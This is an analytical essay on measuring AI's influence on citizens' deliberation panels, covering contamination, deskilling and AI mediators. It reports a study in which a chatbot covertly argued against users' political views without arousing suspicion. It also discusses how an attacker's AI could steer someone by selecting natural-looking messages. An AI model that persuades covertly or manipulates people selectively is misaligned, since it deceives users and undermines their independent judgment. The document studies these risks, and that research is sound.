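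A provenance rule limits the panel to material from before a certain date, or from authors verified as human. A library that stops at 2015 contains no text from modern chatbots. It would help a panel with an old question, such as how much weight to give to future generations, but would be nearly useless for deciding how to regulate a system released last year. Verified authors can write about recent events, but confirming that they wrote the words doesn't establish where their ideas came from. A columnist might write every sentence by hand after talking the subject through with a chatbot.

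| Helper | Source rule | Capability rule | Provenance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's handwritten notes | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| Encyclopedia printed in 2010 | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| World-champion debater | Admits | Excludes | Admits if verification is enough; excludes under a date limit |
| Chatbot that argues worse than most members | Excludes | Admits | Excludes |
| Chatbot that argues better than any member | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
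| New article by a verified human author | Admits | Admits, if the author is no expert persuader | Admits if verification is enough; excludes under a date limit |

For most comparisons, the best choice is probably a source rule for the meetings and a verified-author rule for the reading. A capability rule makes more sense when the panel's job is to give or refuse consent, because members must then be able to check the reasons, whoever offers them. These rules cover only what reaches members during the panel. A member who has consulted a chatbot for years will still be influenced by it, which is a separate problem of contamination.

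### Idealised deliberation as a reference point

Comparison with an unassisted panel can show that AI changed people's conclusions, but not that the change was a mistake. A more informative baseline would be the conclusions people would reach under ideal conditions, with all the relevant information and nobody manipulating them. The definition of steering already depends on a similar idea, since it refers to the reasons people would accept if they inspected them fully.

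Christiano and Dai argued over this idea in 2021. Dai asked how an AI assistant could protect Christiano from someone whose own AI spent a long time trying to convert him to some moral theory. Christiano thought that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as composing one, so an assistant as capable as the attacker could do it. If ideal deliberation were solitary, the assistant could in principle measure how far a message led a person away from it. But Christiano thought ideal deliberation was probably collective, which makes the measurement less clear.

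Christiano described a simple case. Let *X* be the judgment he would reach after ideal deliberation, *X*′ the judgment he actually reaches after talking to people, and *X*″ his assistant's best guess at *X*. An attacker sends him a message designed to distort *X*′, hoping to distort *X*″ as well. If the assistant knows everything the attacker knows, it can foresee the distortion and allow for it, so the attacker can't push *X*″ in a predictable direction. Christiano acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal process that would produce *X*, and that an attacker may know things about other people that the assistant doesn't.

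Dai had in mind a subtler attack, in which an AI optimises an apparently normal conversation about ethics to lead to one conclusion. If the mistake in it were philosophical, neither Christiano nor his assistant could detect it unless they already knew which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to the truth. Christiano suggested that the attacker's AI might generate several messages that a person could plausibly write and send whichever best supports the conclusion. Each message would look natural. The assistant could eventually notice that they all favour the same side, but sound reasoning can also consistently favour one side, and the assistant can't see the discarded messages.

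An unassisted panel might offer a rough substitute for those discarded messages, although neither of them suggested it. Its members' arguments are a sample of what people say when no AI is choosing among the possible arguments. If they raised as many points against a proposal as for it, while almost every point in the assisted panel was in favour, the organisers would have reason to check whether the AI had been selective or had just found better arguments.

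In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that ideal reflection would lead each person to a single answer. He examines the theory that what is valuable for someone is whatever an idealised version of them would value. Full information may not settle what the idealised person values, because their values could depend on the order in which they learn things. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would regard it as insight. It isn't clear whether ideal reflection should include reading it.

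Somebody has to choose the procedure for ideal reflection. If people choose it by their present preferences, they may be torn between several procedures, or may pick a bad one and be unable to recognise the mistake. If their idealised selves choose it, the reasoning is circular. Requiring people to approve of the procedure after going through it doesn't help much, since a skilful brainwasher could make the victim approve of the brainwashing.

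An adviser might lead someone to a conclusion by choosing which arguments they meet first. The person might accept every reason on full inspection, even though a different order would have led them just as legitimately to the opposite view. The definition of steering doesn't make clear whether this counts.

Carlsmith allows that different procedures might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of him would want to spend its resources on eating bricks. Ideal reflection may therefore rule out some conclusions as mistakes but leave many others open. He suggests treating idealised selves as possible advisers whom a person can choose to heed, without giving any of them the final say. An unassisted panel could play a similar role, with the advantage that other people can question its members about their reasons.

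## How AI reaches panels meant to be free of it

Banning AI from a panel's meetings does not rule out contamination, which is AI influence on a panel meant to be free of it. Members may consult a chatbot at home between sessions, and a speaker may have used one to write testimony. Everyone also arrives with views and habits of speech from a society that uses AI routinely. The people who agree to go without AI may also be unusual, which would distort the comparison even without contamination.

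### Members who use AI privately

Nobody appears to have measured how often members of an AI-free citizens' panel use AI anyway. The closest evidence comes from online studies. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans in the summer of 2025 to complete a short survey about drones and privacy. They recorded typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs, and looked for written answers that seemed to come from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which researchers checked whether participants assigned to work without AI did so.

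| People | Estimated share using AI | Basis of the estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey takers from the recruitment site Prolific | Under 10% | Typing, pasting and style of answers | Xu and Malkin |
| Survey takers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk | Over 80% | The same | Xu and Malkin |
| No-AI arm of the productivity experiment | 13% | Direct evidence for 6%, sudden jumps in word count for 7% | *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* |
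| Focus-group participants | About 21% | Similarity of texts | Earlier work cited by Xu and Malkin |

Panel members have less reason to cut corners than people paid a dollar or two to take a survey, but more reason to look things up, because they spend weeks on one question. Asking them not to use AI may help. When Xu and Malkin asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use it, they found no AI use. But zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6 percent, and their method could only detect AI in written answers. It would miss a member who asks a chatbot about nuclear waste on Tuesday and makes the same points in her own words on Saturday.

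Jurors are a closer comparison, since they also deliberate face to face under a rule against outside help. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), a prospective juror in Georgia looked up a murder case with ChatGPT and shared the results with other prospective jurors. The judge held the juror in contempt, released the whole group and postponed the trial by about five months.

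Such cases are hard to count. The National Law Review points out that a court that suspects AI use still has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what it answered and how that affected the verdict. It reported no known civil verdict overturned for this reason by June 2026, but said that misconduct had probably gone undetected. The National Center for State Courts' *Jurors and New Media Research Highlights* describes the same difficulty with jurors' online activity in general. Without knowing how often jurors break the rules, nobody can tell whether judges' warnings work.

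### Briefings and testimony written with AI

AI can also reach members who follow every rule, through the material that organisers give them. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who run assemblies are trying out AI for transcripts, translation, summaries and learning materials. Some organisers use it openly. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a German mini-public whose members could question a chatbot built on the experts' material. In Finland, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues tested AI to help members write questions for experts and draft their final statement (*Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*). These uses would be reasonable in an assisted panel, but a busy organiser of an unassisted panel might use the same tools to save time and not think to mention it.

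Mowbray, in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, asked ChatGPT to write briefings for an assembly. Its briefings on assisted dying covered a good range of ethical and legal considerations in clear language. But ChatGPT often cited sources that did not exist, offered no personal testimony or case studies, and tended to agree with the stance of the prompt. An organiser can catch an invented source by looking it up, but will find it much harder to notice that a balanced-looking briefing leans towards the view of whoever requested it.

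Speakers can also bring AI into a panel. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* covers a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, in which the plaintiffs claimed that an expert witness for 3M had used ChatGPT to create more than 80 percent of his report. One of his prompts asked it to show that 3M was "0% at fault". The plaintiffs' lawyers had a strong incentive to uncover this and could question him about it. Nobody at a citizens' assembly has quite the same incentive, so organisers should ask every speaker how they used AI and have an expert on the other side check the testimony.

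### Words picked up beforehand

Even if panel members followed the no-AI rule perfectly and had handwritten briefings, they would still live among AI users. Chatbots favour certain words, so tracking those words is one way to see how far AI influence spreads. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for them in 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation so that speakers could not be reading out AI text. They predicted how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by using other words whose use had previously followed a similar trend.

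In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its predicted frequency in the second year after ChatGPT's release. It later fell below that prediction, around when people began to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

The team also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent.

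*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but its conclusion about the cause is more cautious, because some of the words were already becoming more popular and AI may only have sped this up. People can also use a word like "meticulous" without adopting anyone's political views. The podcast study is useful mainly because it shows that some of AI's habits reach speech that no AI helped to write.

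### Views picked up beforehand

The best evidence on views comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the field experiment on universal basic income (UBI). The researchers built a chatbot app and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to get to know and trust it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of UBI whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Everyone else had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

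Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a UBI of $1,500 a month 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side, a shift that could easily have been chance. The single open conversation moved it 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to raise UBI, and did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of its users had not come across the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention of UBI. When the chatbot brought it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise UBI had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not change any more.

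So someone who uses AI for unrelated tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets has probably not absorbed much of its opinion on the panel's question. But members who know they will spend several weekends on UBI may well ask a chatbot about it, and Chwalisz and colleagues worry that people who do this will arrive with answers instead of questions. In another part of the UBI study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which in some cases was instructed to present it favourably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on UBI, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The riskiest period for a panel is therefore probably between the invitation and the final vote. Organisers could shorten it by keeping the exact topic secret until the ban on AI takes effect.

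The experiment does not show how a consistent slant across many subjects would affect people over many years. It also could not measure the influence of ordinary chatbots, because the comparison group was using one.

### Who agrees to go without AI

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into the selection problem when it tried to repeat an experiment on programmers. In early 2025 it had found that AI made experienced developers about 20 percent slower. That August it began again with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

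Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR estimated that AI now made the returning developers 18 percent faster and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. It considered them unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were missing.

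A panel could lose its heaviest AI users in the same way. Suppose half the public relies heavily on AI and would move 12 points after consulting an adviser, while the other half would move 4. The average is 8. If two thirds of the heavy users refuse to take part because they might be assigned to the unassisted panel, heavy users make up only a quarter of those who remain, and the average falls to 6. Organisers could give the remaining heavy users extra weight, but this works only if they resemble the ones who refused.

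The timing of refusals also matters. If everyone agrees before the draw to accept either condition, the two panels still resemble each other, though neither resembles the public. If people quit after learning that they can't use AI, the panels differ from the start, and the divergence in their conclusions partly reflects who left. METR expects selection to get worse as AI improves, and losing the skill of deliberating without AI may worsen it further.

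Knowing about the other panel can also change how people behave. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people denied AI may become discouraged and make less effort, or may work harder to prove they can manage without it. Working harder seems more likely among citizens who think they are defending human judgment.

### Dilution and common shift

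Private AI use during the process dilutes the comparison. Suppose AI moves a panel's average answer by *d* points, and a share *c* of the unassisted panel secretly uses AI with the same effect. Then

observed gap = *d*(1 − *c*)

If *d* is 8 points and *c* is 0.3, the measured gap is 5.6 points. The sample needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the organisers would need about twice as many people (1/0.7² ≈ 2). With two panels of 120, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points, even before allowing for shared tables, so the organisers could distinguish the full 8-point gap from chance but not the diluted one.

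Some members of the assisted panel may also ignore the AI. In the productivity experiment, 84 percent of the AI arm used the assistant, while an estimated 13 percent of the other arm used AI anyway. The arms differed by 71 percentage points in AI use, not 100. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed gap in outcomes by the difference in use. In the UBI experiment, assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who met a persuasive argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for people who met such an argument because of the experiment, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

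This correction assumes that each person's AI use affects only that person, which is unrealistic when people meet to exchange arguments. Suppose one member at a table of ten consults a chatbot, and the points she brings back move each of the other nine a quarter as far as they moved her. The table's average then moves (1 + 9 × 0.25)/10, or about a third, of the way to the assisted panel's, although only a tenth of the members broke the rule.

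Dilution makes a real gap between the panels look smaller but does not create one, so it can't be the cause of a large gap. A small gap is ambiguous, because AI may have had little influence or may have reached both panels.

Views that people formed with AI before the panels met cause a common shift, which moves both panels equally. Suppose average support for a policy would be 50 out of 100 without AI, and years of AI advice have raised it to 60. The unassisted panel finishes at 60 and the assisted panel at 68. The divergence is 8 points, although AI's total influence is 18. The other 10 points affect both panels' results, so they cancel out however large the panels are. A slanted briefing that AI helped to write has the same effect if both panels read it.

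Past AI influence can also reduce the divergence between assisted and unassisted panels. People who have already heard most of an adviser's arguments have little reason to change their minds when they hear them again. The two panels might therefore agree almost perfectly in a society that relied on AI for most of its thinking, and a careless reader would take this as proof that AI had no effect.

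Yakura and colleagues could estimate a shared shift in vocabulary because they had years of recordings from before ChatGPT. Comparable records of people's considered views are much rarer.

### Remedies and their costs

Sequestration, keeping members together and offline until they vote, is the surest way to prevent private use of AI. It is impractical for an assembly that meets over several weekends, but organisers could hold a single residential week instead. METR similarly suggests making its own experiments shorter and more intensive, and possibly raising pay, so that more people comply. Fewer people can leave their jobs and children for a week, so the panel may become less representative unless the organisers pay well and provide childcare. Organisers would also have to sequester the assisted panel, or the two panels would differ in their access to newspapers, friends and family as well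 as to AI.

Device rules are much cheaper. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) would forbid jurors to use AI "such as ChatGPT" at any hour until they return a verdict. The Ninth Circuit does not mention chatbots in its instruction on outside research, but it explains why such research is banned and tells jurors to report any exposure immediately. A good rule for a panel would combine these features. Members should be able to admit a lapse without being removed, since the organisers need honest reports to estimate *c*.

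A warning may reduce AI's influence on members who break the rule and use it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with about 3,200 participants in total, in which a warning of a few sentences before a conversation with a persuasive AI reduced the AI's effect by about 46 percent. That is a large benefit for such a short warning, but more than half of the effect remained.

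Surveys that ask members what AI they have used, and for what, are worth running but need careful interpretation. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5 percent of the control arm remembered seeing an AI label they had not been shown. People probably remember typing a question into a chatbot better than they remember a label, but they also have a reason to hide it. They also don't reliably notice influence. Users of the covert UBI chatbot rated it only about 0.1 points more biased, on a five-point scale, than users of the ordinary one.

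Organisers should therefore treat *c* as a range. If they observe a gap of 5.6 points and think 5 to 30 percent of the unassisted panel used AI, the true gap is between about 5.9 and 8 points, ignoring any spread between members. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological risks, accepts that evaluators usually can't foresee every form of contamination and asks them to report what they did to limit it. Panel organisers could likewise report what they did to limit AI use.

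None of these measures deals with a common shift, but organisers could address one by recruiting a third panel of people who have hardly ever used AI. Such people are still easy to find in the United States, where the National Law Review puts the share who have used a chatbot at 50 percent in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. However, they are unlikely to be typical of the public. If under-35s made up 40 percent of the public but only 10 percent of a low-exposure panel of 120, the organisers would have to count each young member six times as heavily as each older one. The results would then be about as precise as those of a representative panel of 60. The recruits would also have heard AI's arguments second-hand from friends and colleagues, and whatever led them to avoid AI might affect their other opinions.

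Archived deliberations avoid these problems, because nobody who took part in a deliberative poll in 2010 had talked to a modern chatbot. But they can only provide a baseline for questions that were asked at the time.

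## Whether people can still deliberate well without AI

An unassisted baseline for a new question has to come from a panel of living people, many of whom will be used to AI help. Even if organisers keep AI out completely, the panel may reason worse and so set a lower baseline than a similar panel would have in 2010, because its members have lost the skill of deliberating unaided or never learned it.

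A loss of skill, unlike a shift in opinion common to both panels, mainly affects the unassisted panel, because the assisted panel has an AI to make up for it. Suppose a proposal has ten serious flaws. Before AI, a panel would have found eight. A panel whose members are used to AI finds six without it and nine with it. Comparing these two results would suggest that AI adds three flaws to the total, although the assisted panel found only one more than people used to find by themselves.

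### After ten minutes with a chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from three randomised experiments on 1,222 Americans. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a chatbot for the first part of a short test, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The control group worked alone throughout. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so the skip rate is a rough measure of persistence.

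| Task | People analysed | Solved, after AI / control | Skipped, after AI / control | Gap in solving (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but those with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which probably left more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. Its effect was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

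In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI arm said they had mainly asked for answers. Those participants later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control arm. People chose how to use the chatbot, so the difference doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered their scores, though the groups had scored about equally well beforehand.

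The AI users probably missed some practice that the control group got and became less willing to struggle with a problem, since ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly make an adult forget how fractions work. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a task to take, so working alone feels harder. They tested people right after they used the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. A panel that meets over several weekends might have time to recover.

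Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that doing worse than people who practised is different from getting worse. This matters for panels because a member who learned to argue before chatbots existed may only need to brush up, while one who has always had a chatbot may need to learn from the beginning.

Evidence from schools covers longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48 percent higher than the control group in maths practice, but 17 percent lower in a later exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), these students didn't notice that their performance had suffered. Trattner also cites a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, which estimated that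 AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. That study was not randomised, so its estimates depend on assumptions about how students who adopted AI at different times would have done without it.

### When AI help does no harm

Other experiments found no loss, or even a gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had let it write for them. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, concluded that AI help can improve skills, although laypeople predicted that practising cover letters with an AI tool would impair learning compared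 with practising without it.

*Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised study of 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no significant difference to what students learned or could apply elsewhere. A better essay written with ChatGPT therefore isn't evidence that the writer's own skill has improved or declined.

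How well people deliberate without AI seems to depend a lot on whether they keep thinking for themselves when they have its help. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people did than to how often they asked the AI for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that giving learners feedback on their requests to an AI made them ask for fewer answers and later do better without the AI. So two people who have both used a chatbot daily for five years might bring very different skills to a panel.

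### Doctors who got used to AI

Some evidence on experienced professionals comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the clinics began using AI on some days to spot growths. In the three months before that, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after a short settling-in period, they found one in 22.4 percent of patients when working without AI and 25.3 percent when working with it.

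Detection with AI was three points lower than it had been before AI arrived, but anyone who saw only the later figures would conclude that AI had raised it by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefits of AI because the doctors in the no-AI arm were already used to it. Comparisons between panels could overstate AI's benefits in the same way.

The drop may have had other causes. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment can't rule out other differences between the patients or an effect of the heavier workload. AI usually raises detection, so the low rate even with AI is a reason to suspect that something besides skill changed.

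A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of patients before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

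The trial can't rule out a modest loss, because the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may do worse while they alternate between working with and without AI, then recover once it is gone. A break from AI might help panel members too, but the doctors had plenty of chances to recover their skills on the job, whereas most citizens rarely take part in organised deliberation.

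Aviation has the longest record of how automation affects human skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. These weakened skills are closer to deliberation than manual flying is, but they are still very different from weighing the interests of future generations.

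### Skills without an answer key

These studies measured performance on tasks with right answers to count, and most of the experiments were short. Moral deliberation can't be scored that way and may take weeks. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that research on overreliance has focused on tasks with clear standards. Work on moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of use, is mostly conceptual, according to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026). No published experiment seems to have tested whether groups deliberate worse on a moral question after getting used to AI.

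*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared moral reasoning in groups with and without an AI teammate. Groups with a supportive AI scored 0.86 on how well they backed their claims with reasons, compared with 0.76 for groups without AI. A contrarian AI made almost no difference. The experiment did not test how well the same people reasoned without the AI afterwards.

People's ability to deliberate might decline less than their ability to do maths, because they often argue with friends and family, and on a panel one member can supply a point that another misses. But nobody marks a moral argument wrong, so a decline could go unnoticed for years. The loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues found may be the most relevant result for panels, because members have to get through long briefings and keep talking to people they disagree with.

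Researchers could test this by adapting Trattner's design for studies of fact-checking. They would randomly assign groups to spend several weeks discussing moral questions with AI, discussing them without AI, or doing something unrelated. A month later, every group would deliberate on a new question without AI. Assessors who didn't know what each group had done would score how well members gave reasons, answered objections and described views they rejected, but not whether their conclusions were right. If the AI groups did worse than the groups that practised without AI, they would have missed useful practice. If they also did worse than the groups that did something unrelated, AI would probably have harmed their skills.

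### Seven deliberative muscles

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* treats deliberation as seven "muscles" that grow with practice and weaken without it. It is the full version of the 2026 paper by Chwalisz and colleagues, and is mainly advice for people who run or pay for citizens' assemblies, which DemocracyNext promotes.

| Muscle | AI use likely to weaken it | AI use likely to train it |
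|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | Guessing members' views from their demographics | Asking members to explain their values and find tensions between them |
| Reasoning: weighing evidence | Weighing the competing arguments for members | Turning briefings into podcasts or videos; sorting members' questions to experts |
| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | Writing members' contributions | Translation, captions and prompts to give reasons |
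| Vulnerability: sharing feelings and facing conflict | Softening harsh language; simulating personal testimony | Pointing out objections the group has passed over |
| Collaboration: reaching a shared judgment | Presenting a finished summary as the group's view | Drafting a summary for members to revise |
| Imagination: picturing alternatives | Supplying the possible futures | Finding precedents; modelling what a change might do |
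| Facilitation: guiding a discussion | Deciding who speaks and when | Privately prompting inexperienced facilitators |

The paper uses a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which is to take the tool away and see whether the skill remains. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. By this test, using AI for captions and scheduling takes almost no practice away from members. Using it to draft a summary takes away some, which may be worthwhile if it lets people who speak different languages take part. A 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, worked in seven languages with AI summaries that facilitators had checked. But when AI groups the ideas and draws conclusions from them, members no longer do the part of the work that one facilitator called "the heart of the process".

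Shutaro Aoyama helped develop an app that asks assembly members in Japan to reflect before they talk. He warns that even a tool meant to train people can produce a coherent view and present it as the user's own. He calls this "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience). In one experiment, however, AI-guided reflection improved people's later discussion.

Few AI tools for deliberation have been put through Krakauer's test, so most of the advice in the table is informed guesswork. DemocracyNext cites Liu and colleagues as evidence that relying on AI makes reasoning skills atrophy, but they tested people only in the few minutes after the AI was taken away. The benefits DemocracyNext's paper reports from past assemblies, such as more tolerance, trust and interest in politics, are mainly changes in attitudes and habits. They don't establish that someone who has deliberated about nuclear waste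 will reason better about assisted dying. The paper calls for long-term studies to measure these capacities.

### Panels for practice

If the skill does weaken without use, a second reason to run unassisted panels is to keep people in practice. DemocracyNext warns that a society whose deliberation depends on a few AI providers is vulnerable if prices rise or access ends. Such a society would also be in trouble if it discovered that its AI advisers were slanted and nobody could still deliberate without them. Losing the ability to do mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are reliable, but comparing unassisted with AI-assisted deliberation is meant to test whether AI advisers are reliable too.

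A panel run for practice would look different from one run for comparison. A comparison needs members chosen by lot, preferably new ones each time, because people who have served before no longer resemble the public. Volunteers are fine for practice, and they should come back often. The panels being compared should have the same style of facilitation, but a practice panel's facilitator should gradually step back so that members learn to run the discussion themselves. DemocracyNext points out that even a human facilitator can leave a group no better at managing without one if the facilitator does all the work.

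A practice panel would also need less strict rules on AI than a panel used for comparison. A member who secretly consulted a chatbot would mostly lose some of her own practice, whereas she would contaminate a comparison. Organisers could even allow AI that asks members questions before a session, as long as they sometimes checked how well the group deliberated without it.

Practice also requires far more people than a comparison does. A panel of 120 may be enough to make a comparison on behalf of a whole country, but even with a new panel of that size every week, a country with 50 million adults would need about 8,000 years to give each of them one turn. Most of the practice would have to happen in schools, workplaces and local associations, where DemocracyNext thinks its advice also applies.

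Comparison panels could begin with a warm-up weekend without AI on an unrelated question, an idea borrowed from practice panels. Both panels would need it, or the unassisted panel would have an unfair advantage. The comparison would then estimate what AI adds for people who have recently practised without it, which seems a fairer test than taking AI away on the first morning. The warm-up might also help show whether the baseline has declined. If heavy AI users started out worse than similar light users and then caught up, lack of practice would be a likely explanation. Improvement alone would be weak evidence, because a warm-up would probably have helped people in 2010 as well.

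## Experiments on AI-mediated and human-led group deliberation

Several teams have compared groups that deliberate with and without AI, though on a much smaller scale than two citizens' panels. The participants are usually strangers who type to one another online for a few minutes. Most experiments test an AI mediator rather than an AI adviser. They still give some idea of how panels might diverge and how organisers could miss it.

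### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator designed to write a statement that everyone in a divided group can accept. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK.

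The members of a group, usually five, never talk to one another. Each spends five minutes writing a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from these paragraphs. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on what that member wrote. The software picks a winner from these predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting in which near-identical candidates can't split the vote. It repeats this to produce a few winning statements, which the members rank for themselves. They then criticise the top one in private, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a revised set. A round takes about 15 minutes.

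Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. This training favors statements that people will endorse. People may endorse a statement because it gives good reasons, or because it is vague enough for everyone to read their own view into it. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may get a well-written but inaccurate statement.

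### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn up to about 50 percent more if the group liked their statements best. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time.

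The machine's lead over the amateur mediators was modest. Its statements were also longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected people's ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more after adjustment for length. A separate set of 155 judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions, or in whether they included the minority's.

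The human mediators could not revise their statements, because their groups skipped the criticism stage. In the other experiments, members preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have liked any statement that came after more effort, so the team ran an extra experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but only one version of the machine received them, and groups preferred that version's revisions. Revising a statement in response to criticism may therefore matter at least as much as replacing an amateur mediator with the machine, and a human mediator can do this too. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

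### Agreement and the weight given to minorities

Members also rated their position on each question before and after the session. The team measured agreement within a group as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, equivalent to one group in five moving from a three–two split to a four–one split while the rest stayed the same. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23 to 39 percent.

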